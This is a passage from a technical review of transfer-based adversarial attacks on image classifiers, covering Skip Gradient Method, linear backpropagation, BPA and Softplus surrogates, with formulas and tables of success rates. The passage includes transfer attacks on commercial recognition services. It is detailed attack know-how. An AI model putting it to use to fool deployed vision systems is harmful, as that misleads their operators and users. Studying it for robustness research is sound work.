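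The additive formula for transfer rates lets us test whether similarity is needed to explain why transfer is higher in one direction than the other. Under GI-FGSM, transfer is 23.2 points higher from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50 than in reverse, and 5.2 points higher from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than in reverse. If source strength and target fragility explain both gaps, transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 should be 28.4 points higher than in reverse. The actual gap is 30.4, so source strength and fragility are enough for this attack. Under P2FA, the formula predicts a gap of 12.5 points and the actual gap is 27.9, but several of those rates are close to 100%, where differences between networks shrink.

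VGG networks resist transferred examples in some tests. In the 2020 study of Bayesian neural networks, VGG networks with batch normalization were the hardest to fool with adversarial examples made on other architectures. Examples made on a 110-layer ResNet fooled VGG-16 12.7% of the time and a wide ResNet 26.3% of the time.

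## Skip connections and depth

Skip connections give the gradient many paths from the loss to the pixels, whereas a VGG network gives it only one. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued that these shortcuts make it easy to craft adversarial examples that transfer, and that transfer improves with the number of skip connections. Their attack based on this idea works well, but their results are much weaker evidence that the number of skip connections is the reason.

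### Paths through a stack of residual blocks

Take three residual blocks in a row:

$$z_1 = z_0 + f_1(z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + f_2(z_1), \qquad z_3 = z_2 + f_3(z_2).$$

Here $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are residual modules, the groups of layers that the skip connections bypass. Write $f_i'$ for the table of derivatives of module $i$, and 1 for the identity. Block $i$ has the derivative $1 + f_i'$, so the chain rule gives

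$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1 + f_3')(1 + f_2')(1 + f_1').$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$1 + (f_1' + f_2' + f_3') + (f_3'f_2' + f_3'f_1' + f_2'f_1') + f_3'f_2'f_1'.$$

Each of the eight terms is one path for the gradient. The first bypasses all three modules, and the last goes through all of them. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths. Wu, Wang and colleagues follow Veit and colleagues (2016) in viewing a residual network as a collection of paths of different lengths.

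Their attack, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), multiplies the derivative of every module by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1 + \gamma f_3')(1 + \gamma f_2')(1 + \gamma f_1').$$

A path through $k$ modules then has weight $\gamma^k$, whichever modules they are. The table shows the case of three blocks and $\gamma = 0.5$. The last two columns are calculated as if all paths carried gradients of equal size, which is a simplification.

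| Modules on the path | Number of paths | Weight of each path | Share of the total without decay | Share of the total with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 37.5% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 12.5% | 3.7% |

With three blocks and a decay factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, the average path goes through 1 module, compared with 1.5 without decay. For $L$ blocks, decay reduces the average from $L/2$ to $\gamma L/(1+\gamma)$. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, so its average path shortens from 25 modules to about 17 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and to about 8 at $\gamma = 0.2$.

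SGM changes only the backward pass, and the extra multiplication adds almost no compute. It has an effect because it shrinks the gradient along long paths more than along short ones. Shrinking the whole gradient equally would make no difference, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

Real ResNets differ slightly from the formula. In most of them, a ReLU follows each sum, and a few skip connections contain a small convolution that changes the size of the feature map. Even the path that skips every module therefore alters the gradient somewhat.

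### How much SGM adds

Wu, Wang and colleagues first studied the last three of ResNet-18's eight blocks. They ran I-FGSM with a budget of 16 on 5,000 ImageNet images, sending the gradient through either the skip connection or the module at each of the three blocks. The ordinary attack fooled VGG-19 52.52% of the time. When the gradient skipped the last two modules, the rate rose to 62.10%. Sending the gradient through all three modules worked worst. Skipping too much also hurts transfer, because a gradient that avoids every module contains little information about the input. The decay factor is a compromise between using every module and skipping them all.

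They then used eight surrogates to attack Inception-v3, with ten steps of PGD, the same budget and $\gamma = 0.5$. The table gives transfer rates in percent. The number of blocks follows from the depth, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have two layers per block, the deeper ResNets have three, and two layers lie outside the blocks.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain in points |
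|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23 | 28.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38 | 43.43 | 19.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80 | 36.71 | 13.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98 | 38.38 | 15.40 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56 | 44.84 | 18.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | dense links | 30.71 | 57.38 | 26.67 |
| DenseNet-169 | dense links | 30.90 | 60.45 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-201 | dense links | 36.01 | 65.48 | 29.47 |

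A DenseNet layer concatenates its input with its output instead of adding the two. Its gradient therefore still splits into a direct part and a part that goes through the layer, and SGM can weaken the second part. All eight surrogates classified the 5,000 images correctly, but the selection did not require Inception-v3 to do so, so the rates may include a few images that it misclassifies even without an attack. These would raise both columns by similar amounts and leave the gains almost unchanged.

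SGM also produces large gains against other targets. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it raised the transfer rate from ResNet-152 to VGG-19 from 45.03% to 79.90%. The rate against SENet-154, a very deep residual network that learns how much weight to give each channel, rose from 29.35% to 61.83%.

PGD is a weak baseline. Adding SGM to PGD on DenseNet-201 raised transfer to VGG-19 by 25.1 points, but adding it to an attack that already used momentum and random resizing raised transfer by only 5.8 points, from 87.2% to 93.0%. Against Inception-ResNet-v2, the gains were 29.1 and 9.5 points. Much, but not all, of SGM's gain over PGD therefore overlaps with the gains from momentum and random resizing.

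SGM also improved transfer less for a single-step attack. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it raised FGSM's transfer to VGG-19 by 5.6 points and ten-step PGD's by 34.9 points. The two experiments used different values of $\gamma$, but the smaller gain for FGSM fits the idea that SGM mainly corrects for overfitting to the surrogate, which is greater when an attack takes many steps.

### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

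The PGD column is the fairest test of the networks themselves, because PGD does not alter the gradient. Transfer from the five ResNets ranges from 22.80% to 26.56%. Going from 8 blocks to 50 raises transfer by only 3.3 points, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are both weaker surrogates than ResNet-18. Adding skip connections alone has almost no effect on transfer from a ResNet here, so the altered gradient accounts for most of the gain in transfer.

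The SGM column fits the claim better within a single family. Transfer rises from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, and from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. But the pattern does not hold across all the ResNets. ResNet-34 transfers better than ResNet-101, which has twice as many blocks, and comes within 1.5 points of ResNet-152, which has three times as many.

DenseNets gain the most from SGM, and Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to their skip connections, estimating that DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many as ResNet-152. But the table uses the same decay factor, $\gamma = 0.5$, for every surrogate, and this value suits DenseNets. In a separate sweep, ResNets did best near 0.2. With that setting, ResNet-152's success rate against Inception-v3 is 57.22% instead of 44.84%. SGM then adds 30.7 points to ResNet-152 and 29.5 points to DenseNet-201, nearly the same gain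 despite the large difference in skip connections. DenseNet-201 still leads by 8.3 points, but it already led by 9.5 points under plain PGD.

DenseNets may well be better surrogates than ResNets, but that advantage exists even without SGM and could come from any difference between the two designs. It also depends on the target and the attack. Against an Inception-v3 trained on other networks' adversarial examples, SGM examples from DenseNet-201 succeeded 41.45% of the time and those from ResNet-152 31.57%. When TI was used to blur the gradient, the order reversed, with 46.11% for DenseNet-201 and 52.62% for ResNet-152.

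A cleaner test would be to train a network twice under the same recipe, once with its skip connections and once without, and compare the two versions as surrogates. The SGM experiments compare two ways of computing the gradient on a network that has skip connections both times, so they cannot replace this test.

### Transformers, and networks with no skip connections

The strongest evidence against a special role for skip connections comes from a follow-up by some of the same researchers. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) applied SGM to vision transformers, MLP-Mixer, Inception-v3 and a network found by automated search.

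The extension to transformers is direct. A transformer block adds the output of an attention layer $A$ to its input, then adds the output of a small MLP $M$ to the result. It is therefore two residual blocks in a row, and its derivative with decay is

$$(1 + \gamma M')(1 + \gamma A') = 1 + \gamma A' + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'A'.$$

A gradient that passes through one layer is multiplied by $\gamma$, and one that passes through both is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. A ViT-B has 12 transformer blocks with two modules each, which gives 24 modules and $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths. A Mixer layer has the same form as a transformer block, with token mixing in place of attention.

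Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but its parallel branches differ in length. A typical block has two branches with one convolution, one with two and one with three. Wang, Mo and colleagues multiply the gradient by $\gamma$ at each convolution, so the gradients through the four branches are scaled by $\gamma$, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$. The short branches act like the skip connections in a ResNet.

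The table compares transfer rates, in percent, for plain PGD and PGD plus SGM, using ten steps, a budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.6$. TNT-S is a transformer that also runs a smaller transformer inside each patch.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | Visformer-S | TNT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.00 → 58.68 | 13.74 → 26.98 | 8.76 → 22.09 | 13.26 → 23.88 |
| ViT-B | 16.34 → 21.04 | 7.61 → 9.13 | 7.27 → 10.48 | 25.99 → 32.57 |
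| Inception-v3 | 29.74 → 45.43 | 29.63 → 44.90 | 5.80 → 11.30 | 10.04 → 17.17 |

With VGG-16 as the target, SGM adds 15.7 points for Inception-v3, which has no skip connections, 13.7 for ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks, and 4.7 for ViT-B, which has 24 modules to skip. The setting of $\gamma$ favours Inception-v3, which does best near 0.6, while ResNet-50 again does best near 0.2. ResNet-50 might gain more than Inception-v3 if each surrogate used its own best value. Even so, SGM clearly doesn't need skip connections to work. Any network whose paths differ in length seems to be enough.

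SGM also improves attacks that are already strong, especially against targets that are still hard to fool. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SIA, which transforms blocks of the image, fooled VGG-16 90.88% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 95.93%. On Visformer-S, SGM raised the rate from 27.88% to 41.90%. SIA was much weaker with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and SGM raised its success rate on VGG-16 from 44.94% to 80.59%.

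SGM also helps targeted attacks from ResNet-50 less when the baseline attack is stronger. With the logit loss, it raised the share of examples that VGG-16 classified as the chosen label from 37.90% to 63.49%. With the stronger attack CFM, it raised the share from 81.86% to 84.52%.

For transformers, the benefit of SGM depends on what the attack already does to the gradient. Adding SGM to TGR, an attack that evens out the gradients inside a ViT, raised the success rate against TNT-S from 39.45% to only 41.02%. Wang, Mo and colleagues also gave attention layers and MLPs separate decay factors and found that transfer was very sensitive to the attention factor.

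In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SGM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fools the thirteen target models 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, the attack it builds on. One of the thirteen is ResNet-50 itself, which MI-FGSM already fools 99.9% of the time. On the other twelve, five of which are defences, the average gain is about 9 points. DIM, which only resizes and pads the image at random, averages 49.6%, and OPS averages 91.2%, so SGM is a modest attack by current standards. The benchmark doesn't combine attacks from different categories, so it doesn't measure how much SGM would add to the strongest of them.

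### Why weakening long paths helps

Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that gradients from the skip connections contain more low-level information about simple patterns that different networks share. Gradients that pass through many modules would then be more specific to the surrogate. Their sweep of the decay factor $\gamma$ is consistent with this explanation, since transfer from DenseNets improved as $\gamma$ decreased to about 0.5 and then worsened. They argue that below 0.5 the attack loses too much of the high-level information that distinguishes classes.

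Wang, Mo and colleagues looked for the same effect visually by mapping the image regions that most influence DenseNet-121 as they lowered $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 0.5. The regions spread from small patches to most of the object, while a ResNet-50 target's confidence in the correct label fell, on one image from 16.84% to 0.56%. They mapped four images, all of which the networks had classified with high confidence, so the maps illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

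The paper also gives a theorem for a residual model with two inputs and two outputs, assuming limits on the residual module's slope and curvature. It shows that some $\gamma$ below 1 aligns the attack more closely with the direction that moves an image away from the training data. Earlier work had linked this alignment to better transfer. The model is far simpler than any ResNet, and the theorem doesn't give the value of $\gamma$ or show how much transfer would improve.

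Wu, Wang and colleagues found that decaying the residual gradient made FGSM more successful against the surrogate itself at every budget except the smallest (below 2), with the largest gain at budgets from 4 to 16. Shared features can't explain a gain on the surrogate. More likely, the long paths produce the parts of the gradient that change fastest as the image changes, and removing some of them leaves a direction that stays effective for more of FGSM's single long step. This fits the earlier finding that attacks from smooth surrogates transfer better.

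SGM also changes images more than PGD does, which could account for some of its advantage. On the 0 to 255 scale, the root-mean-square change per pixel value was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI-FGSM. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that the correlation between the Euclidean length of a perturbation and the misclassification rate on commercial services exceeded 0.8. But size can't be the whole explanation, because MI-FGSM changed the images far more than SGM did, yet its examples from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 65.42% of the time, compared with 79.90% for SGM.

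### Depth in convolutional networks

The effect of depth on transfer is hard to isolate because nearly all very deep networks have skip connections, and deeper networks usually also have more weights and higher accuracy. It also seems to depend on the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on VGG-19 became much less successful as the ResNet surrogate grew from 18 to 152 layers, but deeper surrogates tended to do better against SENet-154 and Inception-v3. The researchers suspect that surrogates transfer best to targets of similar depth.

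That explanation could account for the previous section's finding that ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than ResNet-50 against both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T under all five attacks listed. However, ViT-B has 12 blocks, so it isn't obviously closer in depth to ResNet-152, which has 50, than to ResNet-50, which has 16.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested the effect of surrogate depth on attacks against four commercial image-recognition services, run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The researchers sent the services adversarial examples and fitted a regression to estimate how much each of the attacker's choices adds to the misclassification rate. The surrogates classified pictures into ten ImageNet categories. The table gives the estimated effect of depth, in percentage points.

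| Surrogate | Compared with | Change in misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | VGG-11 | +0.06 |
| VGG-16 | VGG-11 | +7.8 |
| VGG-19 | VGG-11 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | +0.2 |

Among the VGG networks, only VGG-16 stands out. The effects for the ResNets are smaller than their standard errors, and adding depth to the regression left the share of variation it explains at 89.9%. The choice of service and attack algorithm accounts for nearly all of that share. On a second task, in which the services guessed the gender of a face, ResNet-50 was about 2 points worse than ResNet-18.

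The researchers conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth beats both shallower and deeper ones. The VGG results only weakly support this. If 16 layers were close to an ideal depth, 13 and 19 layers should also do better than 11, and they don't. The regression also uses only one pretrained network per depth, so it can't separate the effect of 16 layers from the peculiarities of that particular VGG-16. Katzir and Elovici showed that copies of one network can differ as surrogates when only their initial weights differ.

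ResNets give the conclusion slightly better support. When the target was a VGG-16 that the researchers ran themselves, ResNet-34 was a better surrogate than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). ResNet-34 also beat both in Wu, Wang and colleagues' PGD results, but by less than 2 points.

### Depth in vision transformers

Adversarial examples seem to transfer less well among larger vision transformers. Aldahdooh and colleagues crafted examples with FGSM and Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that transfer within a model family fell as the models grew, which they attribute to the number of attention blocks.

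Their models don't vary the number of blocks alone. ViT-L has 24 blocks to ViT-B's 12, but it also has longer token vectors and 304 million weights instead of 87 million. Comparing ViT-S with ViT-B is a closer test of depth, since their ViT-S has 8 blocks and token vectors of the same length as ViT-B's. But ViT-S also has a smaller MLP in each block and is less accurate, at 77.9% compared with 81.8%.

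Increasing a model's size can reduce transfer even if its depth stays the same. DeiT-T and DeiT-B both have 12 blocks, but Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT-B, the larger model, was a slightly weaker surrogate. Lyu and colleagues found that Mixer-L/16 was a weaker surrogate than Mixer-B/16, which is shallower and narrower. These results suggest that smaller models are often better surrogates within a family of patch-based networks, but they do not show whether the number of blocks or the number of weights matters more.

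### ResNet-18 and the length of training

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, SENet-18 (the same design with learned channel weights), MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet (the first Inception network) and DenseNet-121. ResNet-18, one of the shallowest modern CNNs, was the strongest surrogate on average.

They explain this by the curvature of the loss. At every stage of training, the loss around the test images was much less curved for ResNet-18 than for the other four networks. In a regression across all their surrogates, curvature and gradient alignment both predicted transfer, and the regression explained 68% of the variation. Depth alone can't explain ResNet-18's smoother loss, because SENet-18 has the same basic layout and nearly the same depth but a more curved loss.

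They also saved each surrogate after every pass through the training images and found that most surrogates transferred best well before training had finished, when their accuracy was still lower. This complicates any comparison of depths. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM examples from the finished ResNet-18 reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 22.40% accuracy, while examples from an earlier version reduced it to 2.20%.

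The same happened on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of three target models under MI-FGSM with a perturbation budget of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

| Surrogate | SENet-18 | MobileNetV2 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 5.5 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 18.1 | 21.3 | 30.7 |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 2.3 | 11.6 | 18.3 |
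| DenseNet-121, stopped early | 6.0 | 11.3 | 18.2 |

With full training, adversarial examples from the shallow ResNet-18 transfer better to all three targets than those from the much deeper DenseNet-121. Wu, Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with DenseNet-121 fooling Inception-v3 30.71% of the time and ResNet-18 23.23%, although their attack, target and training were all different. With early stopping, the two surrogates transfer almost equally well to MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet, but ResNet-18 keeps an advantage on SENet-18, which has nearly the same design. Much of the difference between the two surrogates therefore came from how long each was trained, and a study that uses finished networks from a public library can't separate this from an effect of depth.

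## Activation functions, max-pooling and linear gradients

SGM shrinks the gradient that flows through a residual module, but the remaining gradient still passes through the module's ReLUs, which block part of it. Max-pooling layers block some of the gradient too. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) and the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) let more of the gradient through, and both make adversarial examples from CNNs transfer better.

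### The linearity hypothesis

The idea behind both attacks goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attributed transfer to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. As an argument for changing the gradient, it has three premises:

- A trained network behaves much like a linear function of its input.
- Networks trained on the same images learn similar linear functions, so a change that raises one network's loss tends to raise the others'.
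- ReLU and max-pooling hide part of this shared function from the gradient, and the hidden part differs from network to network.

If so, a gradient that ignores the blocking should point in a direction that more networks share.

The claim that networks are nearly linear is the weakest of these, since a single FGSM step already crosses many linear pieces. It also undermines the conclusion, because if the surrogate were almost linear, ignoring its ReLUs would hardly change its gradient or help the attacker. The argument requires only a shared linear part that the ReLUs obscure.

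In a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2^{\top}\sigma(W_1^{\top}x)$, the gradient of the output is

$$\nabla_x f = W_1 M W_2,$$

where $M$ is a diagonal table with a 1 for each hidden unit whose input is positive and a 0 for the others. $M$ depends on both the network and the image. Without it, the gradient is $W_1W_2$, which is the same for every image.

Suppose the surrogate has two hidden units with inputs $(0.1, -0.1)$ and output weights $(1, 2)$. The ReLU blocks the second unit, so the gradient at the hidden inputs is $(1, 0)$. LinBP leaves out the ReLU's derivative and gets $(1, 2)$. BPA uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which is about 0.55 at 0.1 and 0.45 at −0.1, so its gradient is about $(0.55, 0.90)$. Suppose also that two targets have the same weights as the surrogate, but only the first unit is active in one and only the second unit is active in the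 other. The table gives the cosine between the attacker's gradient and each target's own.

| Backward rule | Gradient | Target with the same active unit, $(1, 0)$ | Target with the other unit active, $(0, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $(1, 0)$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LinBP | $(1, 2)$ | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| SiLU derivative | $(0.55, 0.90)$ | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Ignoring the ReLU when computing the gradient helps against the target that differs from the surrogate and hurts against the one that resembles it. The effect on the surrogate's score also depends on how far the attacker can raise the hidden inputs. The score starts at 0.1. With a limit of 0.3 per input, following the ReLU gradient raises the score to 0.4, while raising both inputs switches on the second unit and gives 0.8. With a limit of 0.05, the second unit stays off and both choices give 0.15.

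### Taking the ReLUs out

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the hypothesis by making a network more linear. They took a VGG-19 with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10 to 93.34% accuracy, and removed every ReLU in its last two blocks. This lowered its accuracy, so they fine-tuned it and attacked it after each pass through the training data. The table gives transfer rates, in percent, to a wide ResNet and a DenseNet at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale).

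| Source of the gradient | Wide ResNet, FGSM | Wide ResNet, I-FGSM | DenseNet, FGSM | DenseNet, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 39.52 | 64.32 | 39.86 | 61.92 |
| ReLUs deleted, no fine-tuning | 28.70 | 76.70 | 27.42 | 75.02 |
| ReLUs deleted, best stage of fine-tuning | 55.38 | 91.36 | 55.50 | 90.44 |
| LinBP on the original VGG-19 | 55.64 | 91.60 | 55.82 | 89.86 |

Even the damaged network is a better surrogate than the original for I-FGSM. Fine-tuning helps much more, but Guo and colleagues picked the best stage after seeing the transfer rates. For I-FGSM, that stage came around the eightieth pass, just after they lowered the learning rate, and further training reduced transfer. Miller and Vosoughi found the same decline in ordinary networks, so some of the advantage in that row may come from stopping early.

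A version trained from scratch without those ReLUs doesn't have this problem. It transferred about as well as the fully fine-tuned network and better than the original, which supports the hypothesis. Another check supports it less. When Guo and colleagues froze the early layers and fine-tuned only the linear ones, transfer rose at first but ended below the original network's. They attribute this to the partly frozen network's reduced learning capacity, but linear later layers alone still don't guarantee a good surrogate.

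LinBP does as well as the best altered network without changing any weights. The benefit therefore seems to come from the backward pass, and the attacker can get it without training anything.

### Linear backpropagation

LinBP runs the surrogate normally and computes the loss from its real predictions. On the way back, it treats the ReLUs from some layer $k$ onwards as if they weren't there. If $h$ is the input to layer $k$ and $z$ is the network's output, the attack uses

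$$\tilde{\nabla}_x J = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} W_k W_{k+1}\cdots W_d\, \nabla_z J.$$

The layers before $k$ keep their ordinary derivatives, so the gradient still depends on the image.

Residual blocks need a correction. If the module is a one-hidden-layer network like the one above, the ordinary derivative of the block is $1 + W_1MW_2$. In later layers $M$ is mostly zeros, so dropping it makes the module's share of the gradient much larger than the skip connection's, the opposite of what SGM does. Guo and colleagues therefore use $1 + \alpha W_1W_2$, with a separate factor for each block:

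$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert W_1MW_2\rVert_2}{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_2}.$$

In the example with two hidden units, the ReLU gradient has length 1 and the LinBP gradient has length $\sqrt{5}$, so $\alpha$ is about 0.45. The module then sends back $(0.45, 0.89)$, which has the direction of the LinBP gradient and the length of the ReLU gradient.

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly. They ran each attack for 300 steps and applied LinBP to the last eight of the network's 16 blocks. At a budget of 0.05, about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, I-FGSM fooled five other CNNs 38.64% of the time on average. SGM with its best decay factor raised this to 52.12%, and LinBP raised it to 75.53%. With LinBP, transfer rose from 27.78% to 61.02% on Inception-v3 and from 51.34% to 89.18% on DenseNet. Adding SGM to LinBP raised the average only to 78.88%, so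 the two attacks probably remove much of the same surrogate-specific gradient.

LinBP keeps most of its gain when added to stronger baselines than I-FGSM. It raised transfer from 49.98% to 82.27% for a PGD attack that adds fresh random noise at every step, and from 52.22% to 79.95% for DIM with momentum. It also works without skip connections, raising average transfer from 44.11% to 87.32% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16.

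The gain is much smaller for single-step attacks. At 0.05, LinBP raised FGSM's average transfer from ResNet-50 by only 3.4 points, to 39.45%. It also made FGSM more successful against the surrogate itself. On CIFAR-10, success against the VGG-19 surrogate rose from 66.68% to 92.50% at 0.03. For a very small step, no direction beats the true gradient, so LinBP can do better here only because FGSM's step is long enough to switch units on and off. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) accordingly also treats LinBP as a method for white-box attacks and for computing gradients in training.

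At small budgets, where fewer units change state, LinBP weakens the attack on its own surrogate. At 4/255, it lowered the success of PGD against the Inception-v3 surrogate from 99.96% to 96.28%, although it still raised transfer.

LinBP can also reduce transfer to networks that resemble the surrogate. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 16, it lowered Guo and colleagues' success rates from 84.34% to 73.14% on a wide ResNet, from 78.90% to 70.32% on ResNeXt (a ResNet variant with grouped convolutions), and from 68.52% to 62.98% on DenseNet. The rate rose from 62.32% to 75.06% on VGG-19 and from 21.52% to 46.64% on PyramidNet, a very deep network trained with heavy augmentation. This matches the two-unit example. Networks close to the surrogate apparently share some of its pattern of active units, so the ways ReLUs cut the gradient are only partly specific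 to each network. At smaller budgets LinBP helped against all of these targets.

### The Backward Propagation Attack

Wang, Tong and He (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* that the loss of gradient at ReLU and max-pooling layers, which they call truncation, harms transfer. They tested this with a momentum attack on ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 8. When they deleted a random half of the gradient values between two stages of the network, transfer to DenseNet fell from 51.26% to 49.52%. Deleting 90% lowered it to 39.82%. These drops are small for such heavy deletion, so the amount of missing gradient can't be the main problem. Random deletions probably average out over the attack's ten steps, whereas a ReLU tends to block the same units at each step.

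Restoring the gradient that the ReLUs removed had a larger effect. Turning a random half of the zeros in the ReLU derivative into ones raised transfer to DenseNet to 60.74%. Turning all of them into ones, as LinBP does, did no better, at 60.44%. For max-pooling, replacing about 30% of the zeros worked best, with 57.16% on DenseNet. Replacing all of them gave 48.34%, below the ordinary attack. Transfer also fell below the ordinary attack on the other five ordinary targets, but three adversarially trained targets became easier to fool.

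BPA replaces both derivatives with graded ones. For each ReLU it uses the derivative of SiLU, which is the function $z\,\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma$ the sigmoid:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[z\,\sigma(z)\big] = \sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\big).$$

The derivative of SiLU is 0.5 at zero and approaches the ReLU's values of 1 and 0 for large positive and negative inputs. It rises slightly above 1 for inputs over about 1.3 and falls slightly below 0 for inputs under about −1.3 before approaching those limits. An inactive unit therefore passes almost half its gradient when its input is just below zero, and almost none when its input is strongly negative.

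For max-pooling, BPA divides the gradient among the positions in each window according to their values $z_j$:

$$\text{weight of position } j = \frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v} e^{t z_v}}.$$

The sum runs over the window, and $t$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the largest value. For a window with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, ordinary max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the first position. With $t = 10$, the setting for ResNet-50, the first position receives 73% and the second 27%. With $t = 1$, the setting for VGG-19, the shares are 35%, 32%, 17% and 16%.

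The following table separates the effects of the two changes. It gives the transfer rate, in percent, of ten-step PGD from ResNet-50 at a budget of 8, on images that all targets classified correctly. PNASNet is a CNN found by automated search, and the last column is an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several networks.

| Change to the backward pass | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | MobileNet-v2 | PNASNet | Adversarially trained network |
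|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.34 | 36.86 | 36.12 | 13.46 | 5.52 |
| ReLU ignored (LinBP) | 27.22 | 59.34 | 59.74 | 22.68 | 7.88 |
| SiLU derivative for ReLU | 29.38 | 62.80 | 61.82 | 24.98 | 8.90 |
| Softmax weights for max-pooling | 20.26 | 44.66 | 42.82 | 17.12 | 7.74 |
| Both BPA changes | 35.36 | 70.70 | 68.90 | 32.52 | 12.40 |

Of the two ReLU rules, LinBP has the more linear gradient, but the SiLU derivative transfers better to every target, so a more linear gradient is not always better. The margin is small, however, and the comparison uses a single surrogate. On DenseNet, LinBP adds 22.5 points and the SiLU derivative adds 25.9. The pooling change adds 7.8 points on DenseNet by itself and almost as many on top of the SiLU derivative, which is a large gain for a network with only one max-pooling layer.

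The advantages of LinBP and BPA shrink with a better baseline. Over nine targets, PGD averages 17.6%, LinBP 29.3% and BPA 37.1%. On top of VMI-FGSM, which starts at 41.2%, LinBP reaches 45.2% and BPA 53.5%. With an attack that rescales the image's frequency components, BPA leads LinBP by only 2.25 points. Wang, Tong and He also combined BPA with DIM, TIM and a third attack on the input, but the BPA results are identical for all three attacks on every target, almost certainly because of a copying error.

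They support their explanation with a direct measurement. They added each image's gradient, multiplied by a fixed step size, to the image and divided the resulting rise in the surrogate's loss by the step size. The score was 240.51 with BPA and 149.23 with ordinary backpropagation. However, a longer gradient moves the image further, so it scores higher even if its direction is no better. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, not its length, so the higher score is weak evidence about transfer.

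### Conflicting results for VGG-19

Wang, Tong and He found that LinBP barely helped with a VGG surrogate, although it should help most there because all of a VGG network's gradient has to pass through its ReLUs. With VGG-19 as the surrogate on ImageNet, PGD fooled DenseNet 25.82% of the time, LinBP 27.60% and BPA 47.98%. With momentum, LinBP was no better than the plain attack (36.84% against 37.02%). LinBP slightly reduced the success of targeted attacks, and they suggest that changing the ReLU derivative may make the gradient imprecise in a network without skip connections.

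Guo and colleagues' results don't fit that explanation, since LinBP roughly doubled transfer from Inception-v3, which has no skip connections either. The two papers' CIFAR-10 results also conflict. For PGD from VGG-19 to a wide ResNet at a budget of 8, Guo and colleagues report a rise from 74.94% to 95.42% with LinBP, while Wang, Tong and He report a rise from 65.94% to 67.88% with LinBP and to 74.38% with BPA. The number of steps may account for some of this, as Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and Wang, Tong and He usually ran ten. Differences between their LinBP implementations could also matter. BPA's lead over LinBP is therefore less certain on VGG networks than on ResNet-50.

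### Replacing ReLU with Softplus

Unlike LinBP and BPA, which leave the surrogate's predictions unchanged, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) changes the network itself. In *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) observe that some images fool several networks when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better than those made from other images. They suggest that such images lie where training data are sparse and networks are poorly trained. If so, a transferable attack should push any image towards sparse regions, and IAA alters the surrogate so that its gradient points more closely in that direction.

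The alteration has two parts. IAA replaces each ReLU with Softplus,

$$\mathrm{Softplus}_{\beta}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

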